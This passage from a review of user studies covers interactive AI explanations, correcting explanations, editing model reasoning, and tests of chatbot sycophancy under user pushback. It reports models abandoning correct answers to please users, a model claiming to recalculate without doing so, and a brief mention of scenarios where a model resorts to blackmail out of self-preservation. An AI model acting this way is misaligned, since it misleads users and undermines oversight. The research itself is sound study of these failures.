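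Similar evidence exists for language models that explain themselves, although it comes from one-off explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer altered questions, first without its explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions over 700 questions.

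The illusion could lead to overreliance because people who think they know why a classifier reached its decision have less reason to check it. He and colleagues found that participants who reported more understanding and trust also overrelied more. However, they did not ask participants to explain the classifier and then rate themselves again, so they did not test for the illusion directly. The illusion also doesn't easily explain the results for the GPT-4 group, which overrelied more than the dashboard group despite reporting slightly, though not significantly, less trust. Its members may have found the chatbot's fluent arguments persuasive without feeling that they understood the classifier. Tiredness could also have contributed, since they took 62 minutes on average, compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

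### Conclusions that an explanation does not support

People can also understand everything in an explanation and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi studied how this happens by interviewing nine people with no training in machine learning. The model being explained was a small neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit, and it had given an applicant called Alex a score of 31.

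Participants saw three explanations of this score, one at a time. The first gave feature-importance scores, which could be positive or negative. The second was a counterfactual showing the smallest set of changes that would produce a better outcome. The third was a set of curves, each showing how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same. After each explanation, the interviewer asked four questions, which no single explanation could fully answer.

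| Question about Alex | Feature importance | Counterfactual | Curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact? | Yes | No | No |
| Did this feature's current value raise or lower the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would a higher value lead to a higher score? | No | No | Yes |
| What could Alex change to reach a score of 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

Participants usually answered correctly when the explanation contained the answer. When it did not, they seldom noticed and made an assumption instead. All nine tried to rank the features by the shape of their curves, and seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. One participant saw that three features had contributed negatively and concluded that Alex needed to increase them. But a negative contribution doesn't show whether a feature should be increased or decreased. For example, an applicant's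 number of loans might count against them both when it is very low and when it is very high.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", after a term from software development. A leaky explanation hides details of how it works to keep things simple, but readers need those details to know what they can conclude from it. The same explanation can be adequate for one question and leaky for another.

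Giving people more explanations did not reliably help. When participants saw all three explanations together, they tended to stick with the one they liked best and treated the others as confirmation. They then used a conversational explainer that, much like SimXAI, matched each question to a suitable explanation. It gave them the right information but did not point out their mistake. One participant, after reading about feature importance, still insisted on ranking the features by their curves.

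Explanation Navigator is a chat system that addresses the mistake first. It responds to a question in four steps:

1. It works out what the user wants to know about the model.
2. It checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer that.
3. If not, it tells the user why not.
4. It then shows an explanation that can answer the question and says why it is suitable.

For instance, a user looking at the curves might ask which feature mattered most. The system replies that a curve shows how the score responds to different values of one feature, not how much that feature contributed to Alex's score. It then shows the feature-importance scores. A language model interprets the question and writes the reply, using stored descriptions of what each explanation method is for, how it works and what it cannot show. Other software calculates the explanations.

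An online experiment with 316 people tested whether this changed how they read explanations when they no longer had the chat. Each person saw either feature importance or the curves for two practice applicants. A third had only the explanation and a short note about it. Another third could question a version of the system that carried out only the first three steps, and the rest had the full system. Those with a chat had to ask at least five questions about each practice applicant.

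The chat then disappeared, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. The explanation contained the answers to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was always an option. The table shows the share of these six questions that people recognized as unanswerable.

| Help during practice | Feature importance | Curves |
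|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat that explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full system | 65.7% | 60.6% |

The full system seems to have taught people to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones, rather than just to choose "cannot tell" more often. If they had only learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, their accuracy on the answerable questions should have fallen. Instead, it rose from 67.6% to 80.4% for feature importance and by 13.4 percentage points for the curves. The improvement was largest when the system combined the correction with another explanation that answered the question. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the two explanations makes the limits of the first one clearer.

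The experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or whether it extends to other mistakes, because the system's stored descriptions included the misreadings from the interviews, and the test covered much the same ones a few minutes later. Another limitation is that people with a chat spent about 50% longer on the study than those without one. The experiment also had no group with an ordinary conversational explainer, so the evidence that such explainers leave misreadings in place comes from only nine interviews.

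People who misread an explanation may not feel that anything is wrong. In Xuan's earlier *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people's ratings of how easy they found an explanation matched how well they understood what it stated. In the Explanation Navigator experiment, these ratings did not change significantly, even though people became much better at recognizing what the explanation left out. A designer who relied on the ratings would have missed this improvement.

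### When the assistant asks the questions

To adapt to its user, an explainer has to ask questions too. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how an assistant's questions affect the way people check its reply. The assistant made recommendations and did not explain a model, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about explanations. Each of the 180 participants used it for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York, and each task had three firm requirements.

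For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would install the lock themselves. The researchers had prepared all the replies in advance with a language model. For each participant, one reply met every requirement and two contained a planted mistake. For example, a reply might recommend a lock that the person could install themselves, as they wished, but that would take two weeks to arrive, when the task required installation within a week.

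People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the reply, compared with 81 seconds for the other group. They felt that the assistant understood their requirements and preferences better, and saw less need to double-check its suggestions. They also accepted 52% of the faulty replies unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group.

Acceptance of correct replies rose by a similar amount, from 61% to 76%, so the questions made people more accepting in general and did not necessarily make them worse at spotting mistakes. Part of this is a real benefit, because the replies suited people's preferences and gave them less reason to ask for changes. In the group without questions, some people presumably rejected a faulty reply because they disliked something other than the mistake, so a stricter measure is the share who named the planted mistake when they requested changes.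 That share fell from 38% to 30%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

More worryingly, people in the group that answered questions caught fewer mistakes in the parts of the reply that the assistant had asked about. When the mistake was in one of those parts, they accepted the reply 60% of the time and named the mistake 23% of the time, compared with 43% and 37% when it was in a part the assistant had not asked about.

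Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People may regard a topic as settled once they have discussed it, which fits Clark and Brennan's account of how speakers establish that they have understood each other. Or they may look less closely at a paragraph that visibly follows their own choice. The experiment cannot separate the two, because whenever the assistant asked a question, it also used the answer. Either way, an explainer that has just asked what the user wants to know should not assume that the user will check its answer carefully.

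### Why the results differ

*Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports mixed findings on whether interactive explanations improve understanding. The experiments above also had mixed results, but they gave participants quite different tasks.

| What the explainer explained | Comparison with the chat | Explainer available in the test? | What the test measured |
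|---|---|---|---|
| Income classifier | The same explanations in a report | No | Predicting the classifier's output |
| Three image classifiers | More time to read | No | Choosing the best classifier from its explanations |
| Bike-rental model | Fixed questions and answers | No | Predicting rentals, knowing the model and its errors |
| Quarto, black holes or sleep | A chat with simpler instructions | No | Knowledge of the topic |
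| Loan classifier | A dashboard, or no explanation | Yes | Decisions made with the classifier's advice |
| Credit-score network | The explanation alone, or a limited chat | No | Knowing what the explanation can answer |

The benefit of chat depends largely on what the comparison group had. Chat helped most when the alternative was studying an unfamiliar explanation alone, as in the experiments with image classifiers and credit scores. It made no measurable difference to understanding when people had a decent dashboard or a well-chosen set of answers. Mindlin and colleagues' experiment is an exception, because both groups had access to the same explanations. The people who asked questions may have benefited from choosing what to read, or from getting the material in smaller portions. A third group that received the same explanations one at a time, in a fixed order, would help separate these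 possibilities.

Taking the explainer away also makes the test harder. Leaving the chat open during the test, as in SimXAI's user study, is fair for a tool people will always have. But it overstates what they have learned, and they need to have learned something to notice a problem they did not think to ask about.

How well people understand a model can also differ from how well they rely on it. Mindlin and colleagues asked people to predict the income classifier's output, whether or not it was correct. A person could do this perfectly and still follow the classifier when it was wrong. People can also improve on a model without understanding it well. Kruschel and colleagues' participants seem to have done this, since their scores on the questions about the rental model were only modest.

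Finally, people can overrely on a model only if it makes mistakes, and it matters whether they can find out about those mistakes. Kruschel and colleagues told participants that the rental model was imperfect and gave them feedback on 16 cases, half of which the model had predicted badly. Participants in the study by He and colleagues had little besides the explanations and their own judgment for spotting the loan classifier's mistakes. If they had accepted every prediction, they would have been right 70% of the time, more often than any of the five groups was. An explanation that persuaded everyone to agree would therefore have raised accuracy in this experiment without anyone catching any of the classifier's mistakes.

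## Studies in which users correct an explanation or edit the reasoning

People in the loan experiment could reject the classifier's advice but could not change the classifier. Other systems let users change later answers by correcting an explanation or the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Which later answers a correction affects depends on where the software puts it.

Suppose the newspaper moderator tells the model that capital letters should not count as a sign of toxicity. The developers could retrain the model on this correction, or the software could store it and add it to the context whenever a similar comment comes up. Otherwise, the correction has no effect outside the current conversation.

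| Route | What changes | How long the correction lasts | What else it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model itself | Until further training overrides it | Any output, for everyone who uses the model |
| Stored memory | The context of later questions | Until someone deletes or replaces the note | Any question for which the software retrieves it, including unrelated ones |
| Current conversation | The context of later replies | Until the chat ends or the text drops out of the context | The rest of the chat |

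All three routes act on new answers, so a better label next time doesn't show whether the explanation of the old one was accurate.

### Retraining a simple classifier

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues proposed in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015) that users should correct a program's predictions by changing its explanations. In their example, an engineer, Alice, wants messages from her colleague Bob to go into her sports folder if they mention hockey. If she moves one of these messages there, the program may learn that everything from Bob is about sports. By changing the explanation instead, she can tell the program that the message belongs there because of its topic, not its sender.

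Their principles cover both the program's explanations and the user's corrections. An explanation should be sound, meaning that it describes the actual model rather than a simpler substitute. It should also be complete without overwhelming the user. Users should be able to make corrections directly in the explanation and undo them. The program should always act on a correction and show its effect, even if the effect is small.

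A complete explanation of a complex model would overwhelm anyone, so Kulesza and colleagues chose a simple model for their prototype, EluciDebug. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, such as hockey and baseball, with a naive Bayes classifier. For each folder, the classifier multiplies the folder's share of the sorted messages by the probability of each word in the new message. It then picks the folder with the higher result. The probability of word w in folder c is:

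Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (P + T)

F is how often the word occurs in the folder's training messages, and T is the total of these counts for all the words the classifier uses. The program adds a small number p, normally 1, to each word's count so that a word that has not yet appeared in a folder does not get a probability of zero. P is the total of these additions.

Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 90 times in total in the hockey folder, and "Canadian" accounts for four of those occurrences. The word's probability is (1 + 4) / (10 + 90), or 5%, where the 1 is p. EluciDebug shows this probability as a bar, and a user who drags the bar higher increases p. If p rises from 1 to 6, the probability becomes (6 + 4) / (15 + 90), or about 9.5%, as if the classifier had seen the word five more times in messages about hockey.

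The program bases its explanations on the same numbers that the classifier uses, so they have little room to be unfaithful. Dragging a bar changes both the explanation and the classifier. The user is making the classifier give "Canadian" more weight from now on, not claiming that it already did.

In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had half an hour to make the classifier as accurate as possible. The classifier started with ten sorted messages, and another 1,185 were available. Forty people could see and edit the explanations as well as sort messages, while the other 37 could only sort. On average, those with explanations sorted 47 messages and made about 61 changes to the words, while the others sorted 182 messages.

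Kulesza and colleagues scored the classifiers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the proportion of messages placed in a folder that belong there with the proportion of messages belonging there that the classifier finds. The classifiers scored 0.85 in the group with explanations and 0.77 in the other group.

However, each classifier used only ten words unless someone added more, a limit meant to keep the explanations readable. When the researchers rebuilt the classifiers using every word in the sorted messages, the group without explanations scored higher (0.94 versus 0.87) because it had sorted many more messages. Correcting explanations therefore seems most useful when examples are scarce or slow to label.

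People with explanations also scored 52% higher on a test of why a classifier would sort new messages as it did. But only they had a chart of that classifier's important words during the test. As in the user studies of TalkToModel, some of the difference may be simply because they could look up the answers more easily.

Always acting on a correction makes sense for email, because Alice decides what belongs in her folders. It is riskier when the correction is a factual claim, because the claim may be false.

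### Storing facts in a memory

A large neural network has no simple control that lets a user change one fact. Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022), in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, point out that editing a network's weights directly can cause uncontrolled changes elsewhere. Their system, TeachMe, leaves the weights unchanged and stores users' corrections as sentences. They relate it to earlier work on explanatory interactive machine learning, citing a 2019 paper by Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting.

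TeachMe answers science questions, and the language model that produces the answers also produces the explanations:

1. The system turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "A magnet can attract a penny."
2. The model writes premises from which the statement would follow. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues call this a proof, although it is looser than a proof in logic.
3. The model judges whether each premise is true and whether the statement follows from them, and the system discards proofs that fail.
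4. The system gives the answer that has the highest-scoring proof.

This order is why the proofs are called faithful. A chatbot asked "why?" explains an answer it has already given, whereas TeachMe's answer depends on which proof scores best. The model also has to accept each premise when asked about it separately. But a proof can meet both conditions and still contain a false premise, and it doesn't explain why the model accepted that premise.

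In TeachMe's main example, the user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. The system answers that it can, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper, and the system stores this sentence in its memory. Its second answer is still yes, but the explanation is now that a penny is made of copper and a magnet can attract copper. The user marks the second premise as false, and the system stores "A magnet cannot attract copper". On the third attempt, it answers that a magnet cannot attract a penny.

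Someone then asks whether a magnet can attract a copper pan. TeachMe searches its memory for up to five sentences that share words with the question and retrieves the one about magnets and copper. It adds this sentence to the model's context and also has the model attempt a proof that starts with it. TeachMe correctly answers that the magnet cannot attract the pan, although nobody has mentioned pans before.

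As in the conversation about the cover letters, TeachMe's second attempt at the penny question gave the same answer for a different reason. The second proof relied on the claim that magnets attract copper, which played no part in the first proof, so it explains the new attempt rather than how TeachMe first reached the answer. It was still useful because it showed the user another mistake to correct.

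#### How much the memory helped

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first tested TeachMe with a simulated user. The system got 25% to 30% of the training questions wrong, and for each of these they added the key fact to its memory. With these facts, its accuracy on new questions was within about 1% of what it achieved with the facts for every training question.

Accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on one set of science questions and from 73.6% to 75.9% on another. Part of this gain only made up for accuracy lost by using proofs, since the model scored 75.2% and 74.1% when it answered directly. The stored facts also introduced errors. On the first set, 74 of the 500 test answers changed from wrong to right, but the net gain was only 22, so about 52 must have changed from right to wrong.

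Eight of the researchers' colleagues then taught TeachMe using five questions that it had answered wrongly. Its accuracy on 26 related questions rose from 38% to 55%. The researchers had picked topics that the system struggled with, so the gain is probably larger than usual. Across all eight users, 41 answers became right and seven became wrong. In one of the seven, TeachMe had to choose which of several options breathes with gills. It first chose salmon, but switched to penguins after retrieving a user's fact that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns.

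#### If the user is wrong

That fact about navigation was true but irrelevant. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues did not test false facts, but the design suggests how the system would handle them. It stores whatever the user enters. The model can still reject a premise it judges to be false, but retrieved sentences also affect those judgments, as the penguin example shows. If the model accepts a false fact, the resulting proof will be as faithful as any other, though it will display the false premise, where another user might notice it.

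The penny example comes close to being such a case. American pennies have been mostly zinc since the early 1980s, so the user's correction was out of date. The final answer was still right because magnets don't attract zinc either. But most British pennies made since 1992 are copper-coated steel, which magnets do attract. For those coins, the correction replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the mistake would stay in the memory for later questions.

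### Finding the step to correct

Reasoning models write much longer explanations than TeachMe's two-line proofs, sometimes with more than 100 steps. Users have to find a mistake in such a long text before they can correct it.

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, studied whether a different layout makes step-by-step solutions easier to check. They had 125 students each check ten solutions to school math problems, nine of which contained a planted error. One group read the solutions as plain text. The others saw the same steps as highlighted text, as lines of code, or as a diagram with arrows between the steps. These students could move through the steps at their own pace but could not edit them. The language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet prepared the displays, but the errors came from an existing dataset,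 so the students were checking mathematics rather than finding out why a model had given an answer.

Students located the faulty step 85.2% of the time with the diagram, about 80% with the code, about 79% with the highlighted text, and 66.1% with plain text. They were also better at judging whether a solution was correct with the diagram than with plain text (85.6% versus 73.5%), but this result is less informative because a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%.

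The interactive versions also had colored variables and a summary of the problem next to the solution, so the layout may have helped as much as the controls. The paper reports the same overall test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which looks like a mistake. Separate comparisons of each format with plain text still support the result for error location.

Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, went further and had software look for the errors. Their system, ReasonDiag, splits the reasoning of a model such as DeepSeek-R1 into sentences and uses a separate language model to work out which earlier sentences each one relies on. It then checks factual claims through a web search and logical steps with a theorem-proving program. It marks suspected errors in red and draws lines to the later steps that rely on them. In a test on 13 reasoning texts, it caught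 80% of the errors on average, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong.

One participant used the ReasonDiag system to examine DeepSeek-R1's answer to a question about a New York Yankees player's 1977 season. The model first recalled some statistics with remarks such as "but I'm not sure", then treated them as established in later steps. The 16 people in the study rated the system highly for locating errors, though there was no comparison group. Several also wanted it to help fix the errors, for example by letting users edit the wrong steps.

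ReasonDiag's lines show that one step logically depends on another. They don't show that a mistake produced the final answer, because a model may not use everything it has written. Correcting an error therefore may not change the answer.

### Editing the reasoning before the answer

Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, let people edit DeepSeek-R1's reasoning in a prototype called Hippo. Another language model, GPT-4o, arranges the reasoning as a tree of topics and picks out places where the user may have something to add, such as an assumption about their budget. Hippo pauses at these places and asks for input. Users can also add, rewrite or delete parts of the tree. Hippo then inserts the edited text where DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning would normally go, and DeepSeek-R1 continues from it to write an answer.

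Sixteen people tried Hippo on one everyday dilemma and a plain-text version on another, and could edit the reasoning in both. One dilemma was whether to confront a friend who stays over, eats your food and uses your things without asking. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with plain text. They also felt more aware of the model's assumptions with Hippo (6.25 versus 4.69), but were not significantly more satisfied with the final answer.

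Participants often didn't edit the text even though they could. Only four typed their own experiences or opinions into the plain text, and one person explained, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start". Even with Hippo, participants seldom changed anything unless it asked them a question. But one person felt that a model that needed to check so often couldn't be very good.

Another participant told Hippo that the friend tended to "gaslight a little", and the answer included advice on what to do about that. This was new information, so it required a new answer and revealed nothing about an earlier one. A participant who deleted a consideration would likewise have been telling the model to leave it out, whether or not it had influenced the model before.

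An ordinary chat message about the friend might have worked just as well, but the study did not test this. Pang and colleagues also did not analyze how the model responded to edits. Hippo highlights the parts of the tree that correspond to each sentence of the answer, but GPT-4o picks those parts by comparing their meaning with the sentence's, so a match is not evidence that the highlighted part caused the sentence.

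In *Co-CoT*, Yoo (2025) proposes a version that needs no special interface. A prompt tells the model to number its reasoning steps, ask the user for changes, and rework any later steps that depend on them. The model must wait for the user's approval before it writes the final answer. In a sample conversation, the user asks how to make language models treat minority dialects fairly, and the model lists steps such as analyzing the causes of unequal performance and collecting more varied training data. When the user objects that underrepresentation isn't the only problem, the model revises the later steps, for instance by adding that developers should correct past labelling mistakes.

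The steps in this example are a plan for developers, so a user who edits them is editing the answer itself. This is a sensible way for the user and the model to draft a plan together, but it doesn't explain how the model came up with the first version. Yoo did not test the method. The prompt requires the final answer to follow the approved steps strictly, but nothing forces the model to comply.

### Do the edited steps determine the answer?

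Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether language models follow altered reasoning. They took problems that a model had solved correctly and introduced a mistake into one step of its written reasoning, such as changing a 2 to a 7 or inserting a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. They then removed everything after that step and had the model continue. The model could ignore the mistake, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model followed the mistake to a wrong answer.

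| Model | School math | Exam questions on many subjects | Hard reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill (7 billion) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed the mistakes more often on tests where they were already less accurate. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in long arithmetic problems, Gemma followed the error 64.5% of the time. The DeepSeek model, which had special training in reasoning, followed mistakes much less often than the others on most tests. Mistakes early in the reasoning had more effect than later ones.

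Some of these figures are probably too high. In a random sample of Gemma's answers, human judges found that the model had followed the mistake in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The three tests ranked in the same order under both methods.

On an easy question, a user's edit to the reasoning may make almost no difference to the answer. That is reassuring if the edit is wrong, but it also means that a user can approve every step without approving the basis of the answer. The study covered only small models and harmful edits to correct reasoning, so it doesn't show how larger models respond to a helpful correction.

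There is some evidence that editing a model's reasoning can improve its answers. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that when researchers deleted a failed approach from a model's unfinished reasoning, the chance of a correct answer rose by roughly 8–14% for both models tested. Failed attempts seem to keep influencing a model even after it has backtracked from them.

When a user objects to a chatbot's mistake, the correction is added to the context but the mistake stays there too. Yoo's method also leaves the mistake in place, while Hippo replaces the old text. If the interface allows it, removing the mistake may work better than arguing with the chatbot.

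Deleting sentences from a model's reasoning has limits too. The model may write the same thing again, so *Thought Branches* measures how many times researchers have to regenerate the text before the deleted content stays out. Some sentences also matter less than they seem to. In test scenarios where a model might resort to blackmail, its sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did, so a user who deleted one in alarm would probably not have changed the outcome much. Users also cannot delete an influence that the reasoning never mentions. The same research found that a hint can shape the reasoning without appearing in it, and that its influence persists after researchers remove the hint.

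Researchers can also write the edit into the model's internal state instead of its context. *VERS* (2026) used a tool to describe a reasoning model's internal state in words. The researchers changed the description to express doubt, converted the change back into numbers and added these to the model's state at a single point. The next paragraph began with doubt in 35.1% of cases, compared with 8.8% without the edit and 6.5% with a random change of the same size. This is good evidence that the edit affected the next step of the reasoning, but the test did not cover final answers or show that the original description was accurate.

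### Edits in ordinary chatbots

Most people cannot edit a chatbot's actual reasoning. As of March 2026, according to Chen and colleagues, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok showed users only summaries of their reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the full text. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) add that the leading closed models don't let developers insert edited reasoning either. Someone who objects to a step in ChatGPT's reasoning is therefore responding to a summary, and the objection reaches the model as an ordinary message.

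Editing a model's reasoning can make its later explanations less reliable. Napa and colleagues tested whether four large open models could detect changes to their reasoning. The researchers altered it in half the cases, for example by deleting the second half or inserting an irrelevant step. The models did only modestly better than chance when warned that the reasoning might have been altered, and no better than chance without the warning. They were about as good at detecting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own.

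If the moderator rewrites a step in the reasoning and later asks why the model let a comment through, the model may well give the moderator's step as its own reason. The software can guard against this by keeping both versions of the reasoning and marking the steps the user changed.

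## Tests of models: how answers and explanations change under user pushback

Users can object to a chatbot's answer even when they can't edit its reasoning. Many experiments test how language models respond to objections, nearly always by checking whether the answer changes. The same model gives the answer and responds to the objection, so any reasons offered come from that model rather than a separate tool.

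### Two rates

In the standard test, the researcher asks a question with a known answer, sends a scripted challenge such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and records whether the model changes its answer. The overall share of changed answers is hard to interpret because a change may replace a right answer or correct a wrong one. It is more useful to measure separately the share of right answers that the model abandons and the share of wrong answers that it corrects, which Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, calls the cave rate and the correction rate.

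Suppose the newspaper tests its moderation model on two batches of 100 comments, each of which is either toxic or acceptable. The first batch is full of sarcasm, which the model often misreads, and the second is straightforward. The tester replies "Are you sure?" to every label. In both batches, the model switches 20% of its right labels and 20% of its wrong ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| Batch | Right at first | Right labels abandoned | Wrong labels repaired | Right afterwards |
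|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 30 | 6 | 14 | 38 |
| Straightforward | 90 | 18 | 2 | 74 |

The model switches 20 labels each time, but the challenge raises accuracy by 8 percentage points in one batch and lowers it by 16 in the other. Lee gives the general rule. If a is the model's accuracy before the challenge, k the cave rate and c the correction rate, the change in accuracy is:

(1 − a)c − ak

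The challenge therefore raises accuracy only when the model's initial accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k), which is 50% in this example. A model that could tell its mistakes from its right answers would have a higher correction rate (c) than cave rate (k), so a challenge could help it even on fairly easy questions.

### Early experiments

*Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, which tested five ways for a user to challenge a model's answer. Three only expressed doubt, and two also appealed to authority, with the user citing a teacher or claiming a doctorate in linguistics. None gave a reason why the answer might be wrong. According to the summary in *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025), overall accuracy always fell after such challenges.

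In the same year, Sharma, Tong and colleagues published *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, credit it with showing that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants. Sharma, Tong and colleagues also found that people, and models trained to imitate people's preferences, often preferred a well-written sycophantic reply.

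Later experiments vary what the challenge contains, and their results are less uniformly bad.

### Doubting an answer and naming another

A user can push back by just doubting the answer ("I think that's wrong") or by suggesting another one ("I think it's Lisbon"), which gives the model something to switch to. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the two separately. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then sent different follow-up messages, keeping the conversation before them the same.

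| User's message | Wrong answers repaired (of 81) | Right answers abandoned (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Disagrees, names no answer | 12 | 71 |
| Names the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Disagrees and names the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| Names a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Disagrees and names a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

The empty challenge did far more harm than good, with a cave rate of 60% and a correction rate of 15%. When the user only named an answer, the model switched to the right one in 70% of the cases where it had been wrong, and dropped its own right answer in 65% of the cases where the user named a wrong one. Whether the named answer was right seems to have made little difference. The model kept its right answer more often when the user named a wrong one and also disagreed openly, though the experiment doesn't show why. According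 to Tran, most of the 15 apparent losses after the user disagreed and named the right answer were scoring errors.

Starting a new chat did not help with the 81 wrong answers, because the model repeated the mistake every time. Across four models, giving the model a sentence from a reference document corrected 67% to 76% of such persistent mistakes when the sentence contained the answer, and at most 12% when it did not. Most of Tran's results are exploratory and come from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

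*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference for other models, including OpenAI's o3. Asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, and making a false counterclaim changed between 15% and 34%.

Newer models do not all follow this pattern. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, mostly with reasoning modes off. The models judged whether the narrators of 240 very short stories had done something wrong. Huang and Zhang used a branch comparison, deleting the user's objection in the control version. The table shows how many percentage points each challenge added to the switching rate.

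| Model | User states the opposite view fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across the ten models in the main analysis, a model's rank under one kind of challenge was almost unrelated to its rank under the other, so a chatbot that stands firm when asked "Are you sure?" may still give way to an opinion. Neither challenge moved Claude Opus 5. The effects were nearly 40 points larger on stories where a model's own verdict varied from run to run, so part of what looks like deference is indecision. But in the models that opinions moved most, about half of the total effect came from stories on which the model had given the same verdict all 21 times.

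### Room to work out the answer

Whether a challenge that gives no reasons does harm can depend on the length of the model's reply. Lee sent "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to four small open models after they had answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers exam questions on many subjects, and ARC, which covers school science. Some runs limited the reply to 96 tokens before the model had to commit to a final answer, and others allowed 1,024.

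| Model and questions | Token limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

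The extra room to reason mostly helped the models correct wrong answers, and had much less effect on how many right answers they abandoned. This may be why Tran found so few corrections after a challenge that gave no argument, since Tran's messages mostly asked for brief answers. Tran's questions also tested recall, and a model can't reason its way to a name it never learned as it can to one of four listed options.

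OLMo-2 7B, one of the models Lee tested, began about 80% of its replies to MMLU questions by conceding to the user, for example with "You're right", but it abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. An opening concession is therefore a poor guide to whether the model has changed its answer, let alone its reasons.

Huang and Zhang found that working through the problem helped in an arithmetic test where the model had to track two counters through many rounds. Without a challenge, 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies showed any calculation. Under most of the polite challenges, 70% to 91% did, and the large majority of those replies ended with the right answer. By contrast, when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, Claude Haiku 4.5 switched its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no calculation, and it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones. In one transcript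 it said it was recalculating, showed no work, and gave a new, wrong value. A user could easily mistake that statement for the reason the answer changed.

Written-out reasoning does not guarantee a right answer either. When Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet's first answer with a full derivation containing an error, Sonnet became less likely to give up the wrong answer after a user disputed it. More general evidence favors reasoning, though. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), eight of nine reasoning models kept to their answers significantly better than GPT-4o did.

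### Arguments and their source

Kim and Khashabi tested whether a model judges an argument differently when it comes from the user. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions and paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model. One answer in each pair was correct, and about half the time it was the model's own. They then showed the model the conflicting answer either as the user's rebuttal or side by side with its own answer, as a neutral judge would see them.

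| How the model saw the other answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side, as a judge | 31% | 56% |
| Formal rebuttal, full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Formal rebuttal, part of the reasoning | 34% | 52% |
| Formal rebuttal, answer only | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

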